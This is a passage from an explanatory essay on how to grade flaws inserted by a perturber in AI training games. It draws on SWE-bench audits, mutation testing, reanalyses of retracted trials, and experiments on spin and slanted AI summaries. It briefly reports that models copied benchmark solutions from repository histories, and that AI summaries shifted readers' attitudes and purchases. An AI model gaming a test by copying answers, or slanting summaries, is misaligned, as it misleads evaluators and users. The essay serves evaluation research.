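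After two rounds of self-play in *SWE-growth*, the student's score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 27.7% to 31.7%. The paper also tested a version of Self-play SWE-RL on the same model, which reached 29.1%, or 29.9% with demonstrations from the teacher. The gap is modest, and repeated evaluations of each model varied by more than a point. *SWE-growth* also acknowledges that with four attempts per bug, one lucky repair can change whether a bug counts as useful.

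### Tests that reject correct code

All of this assumes that the tests give the right answer. The best evidence on how often they don't comes from SWE-bench and its descendants, which researchers have examined more closely than most test suites. The original SWE-bench pairs real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects with the developers' fixes. A model passes if its fix satisfies two sets of tests that it can't see. One set fails before the developers' fix and passes after it. The other passes both times and checks that the model's fix hasn't broken anything else.

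SWE-bench Verified was meant to exclude flawed problems. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and 500 were kept. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, did not consistently solve. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them.

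In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One problem was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The developers happened to name a function `get_annotation`, and the tests imported it by name. A model that solved the problem with a differently named function failed before any test of its behaviour could run. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description never mentioned. For example, developers had fixed three issues with a mathematical function at once, and the tests checked all three even though the description included only one.

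These percentages apply only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model often failed them. Unfair tests should be most common among such problems. The faulty problems it found make up about 16% of all 500 in the benchmark, but nobody gave the remaining 362 the same scrutiny. The audit was also less likely to find tests that are too weak, since models tend to pass those.

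OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. AI agents working with a researcher identified 200 broken tasks. A separate team of engineers, with five reviewing each task, identified 249. The two groups often disagreed about weak tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents and researcher chose in 4.1%.

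Overly strict tests do less damage when a perturber inserts the flaw, because the sound version passes its own tests by construction. But they still cause two kinds of wrong grade. A perturber could rename `get_annotation` everywhere in the program, which would break the tests without affecting anyone who uses the diagrams. The grader would still record a flaw. A repairer could also fix a real bug and fail because its code differs from the original.

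Models may also have seen the answers to tasks drawn from public repositories. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for some tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Removing the history, as Wei and colleagues do, prevents this copying, but a repairer that remembers the sound code from training can still restore it without understanding the flaw.

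### Tests that miss faults

A program that passes all its tests can still be insecure, too untidy for a project's maintainers to accept, or wrong on inputs that nobody tested. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) studied three AI tools' fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified, which runs only the test files that developers edited for the original fix. When Wang and colleagues ran all of the developers' tests, 7.8% of the passing fixes failed.

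They then had a language model write tests that would pass with the developers' fix and fail with the tool's fix, or the reverse. These tests exposed different behaviour in 29.6% of the passing fixes. In one case, a geometry program wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a certain setting was off. The tool's fix skipped the check whenever the setting was off. The new test supplied a coordinate that really was imaginary, and the tool's version accepted it.

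A fix can behave differently from the developers' version without being wrong. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the differing fixes by hand and were certain that 28.6% of them were wrong. Many of the problem descriptions were too vague to settle what the code should do, so a grader who treated every difference as a flaw would have made many unsupported judgements. Combining both kinds of evidence, they estimate that weak tests had inflated the tools' scores by about 6 percentage points.

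The number of wrong fixes researchers find depends heavily on how thorough their tests are. *UTBoost* (2025) used a language model to add tests and identified 36 SWE-bench tasks whose original tests were inadequate. Among fixes that had passed the original tests on these tasks, the new tests rejected 15.7% in SWE-bench Verified and 28.4% in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection from the benchmark. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) later checked 11,041 passing fixes from 30 leading systems across all of SWE-bench Verified. The *UTBoost* tests rejected 105 of these, or about 1%. Their own tests rejected 2,184, or 19.8%, and lowered the top system's score from 78.8% to 62.2%.

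Yu and colleagues got this result partly by using a perturber to improve the tests. They first had a model write tests for the lines of code that a fix could affect. Then they asked it for plausible but wrong fixes that passed the existing tests, and wrote more tests to catch them. This second step raised the number of tasks with at least one newly rejected fix from 198 to 251.

Some of the stronger tests were again too strict and could reject correct code. Yu and colleagues inspected the results by hand and found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the developers' fix. They corrected these tests before counting the 2,184 rejections. Excluding those 53 tasks leaves 1,683 rejections, or about 15%.

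Some of the remaining rejections are debatable too. One task was to change how a program passes a database password to another program. Twenty-five fixes failed a new test because they didn't convert a numerical password to text. Yu and colleagues count these fixes as wrong because the other program accepts only text. But their summary of the task doesn't mention numerical passwords, so an auditor looking for tests that go beyond the description might object to this one.

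The more serious limitation for non-local bugs is the narrow scope of the new tests. To keep the analysis manageable, Yu and colleagues traced the effects of a fix only within the same function or class (a group of related functions). They acknowledge that this may miss connections between different parts of a program. The search would not cover the two files still written to use seconds.

### Changes that alter nothing

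Mutation testing is a standard way to measure how sensitive a set of tests is. Programmers make many copies of a program, each with a small change, such as a plus sign replaced with a minus, and count how many of these "mutants" fail a test. A mutant that fails a test is "killed". If one set of tests kills 90 of 100 mutants and another kills 60, the first is probably better at catching real mistakes.

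A perturber game uses tests to grade changes to code, which is the reverse of mutation testing. When a change breaks no test, either the tests are too weak or the change is harmless, and the result alone doesn't show which.

Some changes are harmless. Suppose a loop counts up from 0 in steps of 1 and continues while the counter is below 10. A perturber changes it to continue while the counter is not equal to 10. The program still does the same thing, so no test can detect the change. Programmers call this an equivalent mutant. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) describes such mutants as a major obstacle to the use of mutation testing in industry, because somebody has to sort them from the mutants that better tests would catch. No method can do this for every program, because whether two programs behave identically is undecidable.

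*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes a system that keeps engineers from spending time on equivalent mutants. The system creates mutants and writes tests to kill them, but engineers review only the tests. A test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant proves that the two behave differently, so the mutant is not equivalent. The system still wastes computing time trying to kill some equivalent mutants, so a language model screens mutants for equivalence to reduce this.

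Yu and colleagues had three models vote on whether each mutant was equivalent to the developers' fix, and used disagreements between the votes and the test results to find faults in the tests. A test was probably too strict if it failed a mutant the models had voted equivalent, and the tests were probably too weak if a mutant voted different passed them all. This method depends on the votes being accurate, and models may be least reliable on changes whose effects are spread over several files.

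The two training games give different scores to a change that breaks no test. Wei and colleagues give the perturber −1, the same as for a submission that doesn't run. This discourages harmless edits, but it also teaches the perturber to avoid subtle bugs that the tests don't reach, the kind a verifier most needs to practise on. *SWE-growth* gives 0 if the edit is otherwise valid, and penalises only edits that break the rules or the program.

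A grader who wants to keep the subtle bugs could search for a new test that gives different results on the two versions, as Wang and colleagues did. Finding one shows that the change affects behaviour, but someone still has to judge whether the new behaviour is wrong. If the search finds none, the change may be harmless, or the search may have missed the input that exposes it.

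## Grading a flawed analysis by whether its conclusion changes

Most statistical analyses are programs too, so a grader can run the sound and flawed versions on the same data and compare the results. But the output is usually an estimate with a margin of error rather than a pass or fail. Almost any flaw will change the estimate a little, so the grader has to decide how large a change has to be to count.

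### Choosing the rule in advance

The grader first runs the sound version and checks that it reproduces the reported result, because otherwise a difference might come from the software or a forgotten setting. The grader then adds the flaw, changes nothing else, and reruns the analysis. Finally, the grader compares the two conclusions using a rule chosen beforehand. Under that rule, the conclusion might count as changed if the estimate changes sign, if it gains or loses statistical significance (usually a p-value below 0.05), if its size changes by more than a set amount, or if the ranking of the options changes.

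Suppose a trial compares the joint-pain drug with a placebo on a 100-point pain scale. The sound analysis includes every patient and finds that the drug lowers pain by 6 points more than the placebo, with a standard error of 2. The perturber excludes everyone who stopped taking the drug, many of whom stopped because it wasn't helping. The estimate rises to 9.6 points, with the same standard error.

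| Rule | Sound version (6 points) | Flawed version (9.6 points) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the estimate | Drug better | Drug better | Unchanged |
| Significance at 0.05 | p = 0.003 | p < 0.001 | Unchanged |
| Size changes by more than 50% | – | 60% higher | Changed |
| Drug lowers pain by at least 5 points | Yes | Yes | Unchanged |
| Drug lowers pain by at least 8 points | No | Yes | Changed |
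| Rank against a rival that lowers pain by 7 points | Second | First | Changed |

With this many rules available, a grader who chose one after seeing the results could award the point to either side.

The best threshold is the point at which somebody would act differently, for the same reason that omitting a risk harms a patient only if that risk would take her past her cut-off. If doctors prescribe the drug only when it lowers pain by at least 8 points, the flaw leads them to prescribe it wrongly, but if they require only 5 points, they prescribe it with or without the flaw.

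Rules that ignore the decision can give odd results. An estimate of 4.0 with a standard error of 2 is significant (p = 0.046), while an estimate of 3.9 is not (p = 0.051), so a flaw that shifts the estimate by 0.1 points can "overturn" a finding. Percentage rules depend on which estimate is the baseline. The flawed estimate above is 60% higher than the sound one, but the sound one is 37.5% lower than the flawed one, so the difference exceeds a 50% threshold only when the grader measures from the sound estimate.

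### Meta-analyses without their retracted trials

Medical researchers have used this procedure on a large scale. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) studied meta-analyses (analyses that pool the results of several trials) that had included trials later retracted. They set out their methods and outcomes in a protocol dated April 2023. They first repeated each meta-analysis with its original data and settings, and kept the 3,902 of 4,095 whose results matched the originals almost exactly. Then they reran these without the retracted trials.

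| What changed after removal | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% |
| Statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Size of the effect, by more than 50% | 15.7% |
| Direction or significance | 20.6% |
| Direction and significance | 3.9% |

Depending on the rule, retracted trials changed the conclusion of one meta-analysis in five or one in 25.

The same flaw is also more likely to reverse the direction of a result when there is less other evidence. The odds of a reversal were 2.6 times as high for a meta-analysis of 10 studies as for one of 20 or more.

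A changed conclusion doesn't always change a decision. In one review, 19 trials suggested that patients were 36% more likely to feel sick on the drug droperidol than on granisetron. Removing the retracted trials left only three, which slightly favoured droperidol, and the difference was no longer significant. A guideline on nausea after surgery cited this review but didn't use that result. Xu and colleagues found 157 guideline documents that drew on reviews with badly affected conclusions, but did not establish how many recommendations would have changed.

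Removing a trial also differs from correcting it, because taking any trial out of a small meta-analysis can change the result, even if the trial was sound. To allow for this, one could remove a sound trial of similar size and see how often that changes the conclusion. Xu and colleagues' closest comparison is between trials retracted for data problems and trials retracted for other reasons. Removal changed significance in 15.7% of meta-analyses in the first group and 16.0% in the second, which would suggest that bad data was not the main cause of these changes. But the percentages and confidence intervals printed for the second group are identical to those for all outcomes that measured benefits, a group more than three times as large, so they may be a copying error.

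Earlier studies reached different results on how much retractions matter. *The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications* cites one study of 229 meta-analyses, in which removing the retracted data did not significantly alter the results, and another of 22 meta-analyses, in which removing the data altered the results of more than half. It also describes a meta-analysis that had found fewer deaths among COVID-19 patients who took ivermectin. That finding disappeared when researchers excluded two publications.

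### How often real errors change a result

A program called statcheck doesn't need the original data to look for errors that reverse a result's significance. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) used it on eight psychology journals. The program finds results in a standard format, such as "t(37) = −4.93, p < .001", recalculates the p-value from the other numbers, and records an inconsistency if the printed value doesn't match. If the mismatch also changes whether the result is significant at 0.05, it records a gross inconsistency.

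The program statcheck allows for rounding. A t-value of 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom gives p = .055, which seems to contradict a printed "p < .05". But the 2.0 could be 2.05 rounded down, which gives p = .0498, so statcheck accepts the result.

Most of the inconsistencies that statcheck finds leave significance unchanged. Of the 16,695 articles with results it could read, about half contained an inconsistency, and about one in eight contained a gross one, meaning one that changes whether a result is significant. *Verifying the accuracy of statistical significance testing in Campbell Collaboration systematic reviews* reports that, in the same data, an average of 10.6% of the results in an article were inconsistent and 1.6% were grossly inconsistent. It also checked 24 of the Campbell Collaboration's own reports and found inconsistencies in 10 and gross ones in 2.

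But statcheck doesn't rerun the analysis. If the p-value is right and the t-value is a misprint, the program may record a reversal that never happened, and readers often can't tell without the data. In a comparison with earlier checks by hand, Nuijten and colleagues found that statcheck read about two-thirds of the results. It flagged more of them as inconsistent (7.2%, against 4.3% by hand) but almost the same share as grossly inconsistent (1.0%, against 0.9%). Statcheck would also miss the patients excluded from the pain trial, because a p-value calculated correctly from the wrong patients still matches its test statistic.

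Researchers who have the data and code can rerun the published analysis, but they then have to separate serious errors from trivial ones. *REPRO-Bench* (2025), a test of whether AI agents can assess the reproducibility of social science papers, scores papers with minor code errors differently from papers with minor display problems, such as rounding. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes a published table in which a number had two significance stars but should have had one, according to the table's legend. Every reproduction disagreed with that cell, including those that were otherwise perfect. A grader who demanded an exact match would have treated the misprint as a failure to reproduce the study.

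Reproducing a result exactly doesn't show that the analysis is right, either, because flawed code will usually reproduce its own flawed result. In *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce published social science results. Teams without AI reproduced results about as often as AI-assisted teams but found significantly more major errors. The AI-assisted teams found 0.4 more major errors per team than teams that gave an AI system only minimal guidance. The journal version came out in May 2026 as *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. The experiment took place no later than early 2025, so the tools were much weaker than today's.

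*LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) notes that the AI-led teams had particular trouble with conceptually flawed code that mishandled the data. The paper proposes a system that writes code, runs it, and revises it until the output matches the published results. This should help recover steps that a published study doesn't describe. But if the published analysis excluded the wrong patients, the system could match its results only by repeating that mistake or making another with the same result.

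### FLAWS and the claims it is meant to break

A training game needs thousands of flaws, and rerunning every analysis would take a lot of work. For FLAWS, Xi and colleagues relied on a language model's judgement instead. For each of 623 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, a model listed the main claims that evidence could prove wrong. For each claim, it altered one or more passages to introduce a conceptual error that undermined the claim, and explained why the altered text was wrong. GPT-5 produced 9,154 errors and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 4,025.

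A fresh copy of the same model then checked each error using the paper, the claim, the original and altered text, and the explanation. It was told to reject an alteration that openly announced an error, only pointed out an existing weakness, or didn't introduce a plausible conceptual oversight, but it was not directly asked whether the claim still held. The check removed 49 of GPT-5's errors and 17 of Gemini's, less than 1% of each. The human annotators who later examined a sample also judged it by reading.

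One example is a paper on reviewers who collude to review each other's submissions. The paper claims that by bidding for the papers they want, colluders can get assigned to as many as 30% of the group's papers in one dataset and 24% in another without being detected. In the original, a bid doubles a reviewer's matching score for a paper. Gemini changed the formula so that a bid adds 0.1 to the score instead.

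In the second dataset, the average text similarity between a reviewer and a paper is 0.52, which gives a matching score of 0.26 without a bid. A bid raises the score to 0.52 under the original formula but only to 0.36 under the altered formula. According to Gemini's explanation, the colluders would be much less successful, so the method no longer supports the claim. This is plausible, but nobody ran the simulation with the altered formula, so the share of papers the colluders obtain might fall from 24% to 5%, or only to 22%.

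FLAWS therefore records a model's opinion about an outcome, although people agreed with most of the errors they checked. To test the outcome in this example, a grader would run the simulation with both formulas and check a criterion chosen beforehand, such as whether colluders still obtain at least 20% of the papers.

Changing only the text also leaves the original formula's figures of 30% and 24% in the altered paper, so the paper reports correct numbers with a false description of the method. If researchers had used the weaker formula, their numbers would probably have been different. To reproduce that error, the perturber would have to edit the code, run it, and write up the new results.

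A model's opinion takes far fewer resources to get than a rerun of the analysis, and it works for theoretical papers, which may have nothing to run.

Xi and colleagues also selected errors for difficulty. They discarded errors that the inserting model considered easy or could find for itself, which left 7% of GPT-5's and 39% of Gemini's. This partly explains the low detection rates. With one guess per paper, the five models found between 5.2% and 9.0% of the errors. GPT-5 found 19.2% with three guesses and about twice that with ten. As with bugs in code, an error that is hard to find isn't necessarily severe.

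People can agree that a mistake is real and still disagree about how severe it is. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 published AI papers, and the model reported an average of 4.66 per paper. The researchers checked 316 of the reported mistakes by hand and confirmed 263. The model and the researchers each marked which ones were "substantive", meaning that they could change some results, alter the interpretation or confuse a typical reader. The model marked 76 and the researchers marked 86, with 62 in common.

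One paper described a dataset of about 0.3 million pairs of items as containing 30 million. Both the model and the human reviewer considered the error substantive because it could mislead readers. But if the mistake was only in the description, correcting it and rerunning the analysis would give the same results. Whether the error does harm depends on how readers use the figure, which a rerun can't measure.

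### Using a reviewer's reaction as the outcome

When a grader can't rerun an analysis, one alternative is to check whether the flaw makes reviewers more critical. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) tries this with language models that write peer reviews.

The researchers describe a paper's reasoning as a chain in which the method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support the main finding. A language model extracted this chain from 133 accepted papers and broke one link at a time, which gave 391 flawed copies. In some copies it presented a correlation as a cause, in others it added a result the experiments never produced, and in others it weakened results without changing the conclusions drawn from them. For comparison, they also made 540 copies with harmless changes to spelling, grammar or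 layout.

Each automatic reviewer assessed the originals and the altered copies. Dycke and Gurevych compared the reviews by the number of comments about the research logic, the share of positive statements, and the overall score. For all 12 reviewers, broken logic did not change any of these measures significantly more than harmless edits did.

They also tested whether the measures could detect any reaction. They created an artificial reviewer by adding a comment about the inserted flaw to existing reviews and lowering the scores. With this reviewer, the difference was significant on all three measures.

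Human annotators judged that about 90% of the edits they examined made the paper less sound, though they often disagreed with one another. The automatic reviews also changed considerably after harmless edits, which could have hidden a small reaction to the flaws. The researchers asked for general reviews rather than a search for errors. They used no model newer than GPT-4.1, so current models may well do better.

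Still, a grader who measured severity with these reviewers would have concluded that broken logic was about as harmful as British spelling. The perturber would have earned little for a serious flaw, and the verifier would have had little reason to look for one.

### Where rerunning fails

Some flawed studies have no correct result to compare with. If pupils volunteered for tutoring, for example, we can't tell from the data how equally motivated pupils would have done without it. Starting from a sound randomised trial doesn't help if the perturber only rewrites the methods section to say that pupils volunteered. The results are still those of the randomised trial, and nobody knows what a study of volunteers would have found.

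A grader could simulate the pupils instead. If tutoring adds 2 marks and the volunteers' greater motivation adds 5, the flawed study will report a gain of 7. But the grader has to assume how much motivation adds. If it added half a mark, the study would report a gain of 2.5, and the same flaw would look minor.

Rerunning the analysis can also miss a flaw when a second error cancels it. In the pain trial, a coding mistake that lowered the estimate by 3.6 points would exactly offset the effect of excluding patients.

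A true conclusion can also rest on an invalid argument. Suppose a later randomised trial finds that tutoring does help. A grader who compared only the conclusions would find no harm in the study of volunteers, even though that study gave little reason to believe its conclusion. Under Dycke and Gurevych's definition, the finding is still unsound, because a sound finding needs results that support it.

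Applying the same method to a case with a different right answer can expose such a flaw. In a simulation where tutoring has no effect, comparing volunteers with other pupils would still show a gain of 5 marks. Averaging the loss over cases like this comes closer to the expected loss than checking one conclusion that happens to be true.

A conclusion can also change when there is no flaw. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents with opposing personas analysed the same data and reached opposing conclusions. At least two of three human reviewers judged 31 of 40 analyses to be free of major methodological errors, including analyses on both sides of each question. The reviewers agreed only modestly (0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so some analyses may have been worse than the majority thought. Even so, a perturber could plausibly reverse a conclusion by replacing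 one reasonable method with another, and a grader who relied on the rerun would wrongly record a serious flaw.

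## Grading misleading or incomplete text by what human readers decide

If a drug summary leaves out that the drug can damage the liver, the harm comes when someone reads the summary and takes the drug. There is no analysis to rerun, so the grader has to find out what people do after reading the summary with and without that fact. One person can't test both versions, because once she has read about the liver damage she can't forget it. The grader therefore gives the two versions to different people and decides at random who gets which, so that only chance makes one group more cautious or better informed at the start than the other.

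### How to run the comparison

Suppose the grader recruits 400 people to test the drug summary. The grader first prepares the sound and flawed versions and checks that they differ only in the liver warning, with the same dose, layout and other wording.

The second step is to set the decision and its right answer before anyone reads the text. For a real patient, the right answer depends on how much pain she would accept to avoid a small risk. The grader doesn't know that, so it is easier to describe a patient and ask readers to choose for him. One case could be a man with mild pain and liver disease, who should not take the drug, and another could be a woman with severe pain and a healthy liver, who should. Without the second case, a reader who refuses every drug would get a perfect score. The grader also sets the losses, say 10 points for giving the man the drug and 2 for denying it to the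 woman. A physician would have to confirm the right answers, so the test still needs some expert judgement.

Next, a computer randomly assigns 200 people to each version. The grader tells them that the study is about how people use drug information, but not that half of them have a summary with a warning missing. Each person then chooses for both patients. The results might look like this:

| Wrong choice | Sound summary | Flawed summary |
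|---|---|---|
| Gives the drug to the man with liver disease | 30 of 200 (15%) | 130 of 200 (65%) |
| Refuses it for the woman with severe pain | 40 of 200 (20%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |

For the man, the omission raises the average loss from 1.5 points to 6.5. For the woman, it lowers the loss from 0.4 to 0.2, because the warning, when included, scares some readers into refusing a drug she needs. If the two kinds of patient are equally common, the effect of the flaw is (5 − 0.2) / 2 = 2.4 points.

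If only 1 patient in 50 is like the man, the effect is about −0.1, and the omission counts as a slight improvement. So the grader also has to decide on the mix of patients in advance.

### Belief, intention and the quality of a decision

Experimenters often ask readers easier questions, such as how likely a drug is to help, how safe it seems, or whether they would take it. The first two measure belief, and the last measures stated intention. To show whether the flaw makes people choose worse, an experiment must give them a decision with a known right answer.

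The three measures can give different results. A reader whose confidence in the drug rises from 6 to 8 out of 10 might have taken it at 6 anyway. A reader who says she would take it might change her mind at the pharmacy. A reader's decision can also change for the better.

Grading readers' decisions requires a way to tell which ones were good, even when the decisions are real purchases. Readers' choices in the investor experiment described earlier could be scored because share prices later showed which picks were right.

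### Spin in medical research

Medical researchers use "spin" to mean reporting that makes a treatment look better than its results justify. An abstract might describe a non-significant difference as a "trend", or omit the main result and report a more favourable minor one. Chiu, Grundy and Bero (2017), in *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, reviewed 35 reports on the practice. In one sample of wound-care trials, 74% of the articles gave at least one non-significant result in the main text, but only 28% of the abstracts did. Every sentence in an abstract that omits these results can be true, so this kind of spin is often non-local.

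Most of the 35 reports counted how often spin occurs, and only one was a randomised trial of its effect on readers. In that trial, *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014), Isabelle Boutron and colleagues used abstracts from 30 cancer trials whose main result was not statistically significant. They randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one abstract each, 150 with spin and 150 without. The clinicians were experienced readers. According to The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, they included trial investigators and people who had published trials, mainly from Europe and North America.

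The clinicians rated the treatment's benefit on a scale from 0 to 10, and spin raised the average rating by 0.71 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice the estimate.

Clinicians who read the spun abstracts also rated the trials 0.59 points less rigorous and were more interested in reading the full article. Perhaps some sensed a problem, and reading the article might have corrected their view of the treatment. Spin made no significant difference to whether they thought another trial was necessary, the question closest to a decision. This experiment therefore shows that spin changed beliefs, but it gives no evidence that the clinicians would have treated patients differently.

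Five years later, the same lead researcher tested spin on patients and their carers in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019). The researchers took 30 real news stories with spin and wrote a version of each without it. Ten stories covered studies in animals or cells, ten early trials without randomisation, and ten later randomised trials. The 900 participants belonged to Inspire, an online community for patients, and each read one version of one story. The researchers replaced the drugs' names with invented ones and did not tell participants what they were testing. They then asked participants how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely).

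| Study in the news story | With spin | Without spin | Difference (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals or cells | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
| Early trial without randomisation | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Later randomised trial | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

These effects are two to three times as large as the effect on clinicians. Boutron and colleagues suggest that clinicians have more practice interpreting research, that abstracts contain less spin than news stories, and that abstracts provide more of the data a reader needs to resist it.

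This again measured belief, but here we have some idea of the truth. The rewritten stories about animal and cell studies included a statement that under 1% of drugs tested at that stage win approval for patients. Although a score of 5.8 isn't a probability of 58%, and approval isn't quite the same as benefit, both groups were probably far too hopeful, and spin increased readers' hopes further.

More than half of the participants said they relied on health news when making health decisions, so spin could plausibly affect those decisions. Readers of the spun stories were also more inclined to say that doctors should offer the treatment soon. But the researchers didn't ask anyone to make a decision that could be scored as right or wrong.

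When the researchers removed the spin, they also added caveats to the stories, such as the figure of 1%, and in 18 of the 30 they changed or deleted an interview with an expert. The table therefore shows the combined effect of slanted wording, missing caveats and enthusiastic experts. That is fine for judging whether such stories mislead people, but a grader who used it to reward a perturber for the slanted wording alone would give too large a reward.

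A grader also could not use these results to rank the stories. Each version had only 15 readers, because the aim was to estimate the average effect of spin across ten stories at a time.

### Summaries written by AI

A language model can slant a text when summarising it, without anyone intending this. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, found that summaries by the models they tested changed the overall sentiment of the source in about 26% of cases. They then recruited 70 people to read either customer reviews of products such as headsets and radios, or a model's summaries of those reviews. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the original reviews.

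In relative terms, people were about 62% more likely to say they would buy. The researchers write "32% more likely" to buy, but 32 is the gap in percentage points.

According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the researchers had also picked examples in which the summary changed the framing drastically, for instance from negative to positive. Such reversals are rare. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues found that across four models, only 1.4% to 2.2% of summaries of Amazon reviews turned a negative review positive. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably discourage buyers. All four models were small or old, and newer ones may distort less.

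The experiment measured stated intention, so it shows only that people's answers differed. Nobody established which products were worth buying, and a summary that changes the tone of a review can still be a good guide. In one example from the earlier version, a customer praised a tablet's apps and appearance at length, then said he was returning it because it had too little storage. The model's summary was mostly about the faults and the return, and the researchers' classifier recorded a shift from neutral to negative. A shopper who decided against the tablet after reading that summary might have chosen well.

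Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, ran a larger test with 2,004 American adults and preregistered their two main hypotheses. Each participant looked at a page of mock search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a topic had the same twelve results, of which four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary written by GPT-4o under instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. A control group saw no summary.

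The summaries only repeated information from the search results. An ideal reader would have ignored them, for the same reason she would ignore the order of information in the stroke leaflet. But real readers moved towards the side the summary presented. On a six-point scale, summaries of benefits shifted attitudes by 0.38 points relative to the control group, and summaries of harms shifted them by 0.40 in the opposite direction.

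Intentions changed less consistently. Summaries of harms lowered people's stated likelihood of doing things such as drinking raw milk by 0.35 points. Summaries of benefits raised it by 0.15 points, which could easily be chance, but the difference between the two shifts could be chance too. Putting the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle strengthened its effect on attitudes but made no significant difference to intentions. A grader who measured attitudes would therefore count the prominent position as a flaw, while one who measured intentions would have no good evidence of harm.

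The control group had no summary, so a balanced summary of the same length would have been a better comparison for measuring the slant's effect. Comparing the two groups given slanted summaries comes closer to isolating that effect, since both had a summary, and their attitudes differed by about 0.77 points. That difference doesn't show which group was worse off. The researchers didn't score any answer as correct, and a grader would struggle to do so on a disputed topic such as fluoridation.

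### A summary that leaves out a car's weaknesses

Of these experiments, Choi, Ghose and colleagues' *When AI Disclosure Backfires* comes closest to testing omission. On a car marketplace in Asia, 152,634 users shopped for cars costing about $62,000 on average. Each saw either no summary of the customer reviews, a balanced summary with headings for strengths and weaknesses, or a summary with only positive points. The researchers also varied whether the label attributed the summary to AI, a human editor or nobody. Over nine months, they recorded who requested a dealer appointment and who bought a car.

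| Label | Appointments, balanced | Appointments, positive only | Purchases, balanced | Purchases, positive only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,752 | 1,934 | 70 | 85 |
| Human editor | 1,709 | 1,905 | 97 | 110 |
| AI | 2,164 | 1,768 | 38 | 87 |

Each of these six groups had about 22,000 users. Without a label, omitting the weaknesses increased appointments by about 10%. Purchases rose from 70 to 85, but a difference that small could be due to chance. With the AI label, the same omission reduced appointments and more than doubled purchases. The effect of an omission can therefore depend on who readers think wrote the text.

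Holtz (2026), in *Generative AI as a market intermediary*, cautions that with so many groups to compare, some differences will look significant by chance, and that the raw comparisons don't account for related observations. He suggests estimating the effect of positive-only summaries and the effect of each label across the whole experiment, instead of treating every combination separately.

These were real decisions with a lot of money at stake, unlike those in the experiments on spin or search results. But the researchers didn't measure whether buyers were happy with their cars. One of the balanced summaries warned of high maintenance costs and difficult parking, and someone who never saw that warning might have bought a car she couldn't afford to run. But Choi and colleagues think that shoppers give too much weight to weaknesses when making such an expensive purchase, so the balanced summary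 might also have put some people off a car they would have liked. The purchase figures are consistent with both possibilities. To tell which happened, a grader would need something like resale records, complaints or a survey of owners a year later.

The omission was also only partial, because the cars had an average of 64 customer reviews each and a careful shopper may have learned about the weaknesses from them.

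### Testing clinicians with flawed drafts

Some medical decisions are easier to score. Suppose an AI system drafts a note from a patient's record and leaves out her penicillin allergy. A grader could give doctors either this draft or a complete one and ask them to prescribe for an infection. The grader would know from the full record that penicillin is wrong for this patient, whatever the doctor believed or intended.

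Measuring what doctors decide is different from measuring whether they can spot a planted error. In the study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians missed most of the omissions, but a missed omission may not change a decision. A doctor who doesn't notice that the penicillin allergy is missing from the note might still routinely ask the patient about allergies before prescribing, or might choose an unrelated drug for other reasons. To find out whether the omission changes her decision, the test has to let her ask the questions and open the records that she could in her own clinic.

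A third group with no draft would show how much worse doctors do with the flawed draft than with none. Suppose 5% of doctors prescribe penicillin with the sound draft, 12% with no draft and 30% with the flawed draft. The effect of the flaw is the 25-point difference between the flawed and sound drafts, while the difference between the flawed draft and no draft is 18 points. A perturber's reward should depend on the first figure. A hospital deciding whether to use the system would want to know the second, along with how often such flaws occur.

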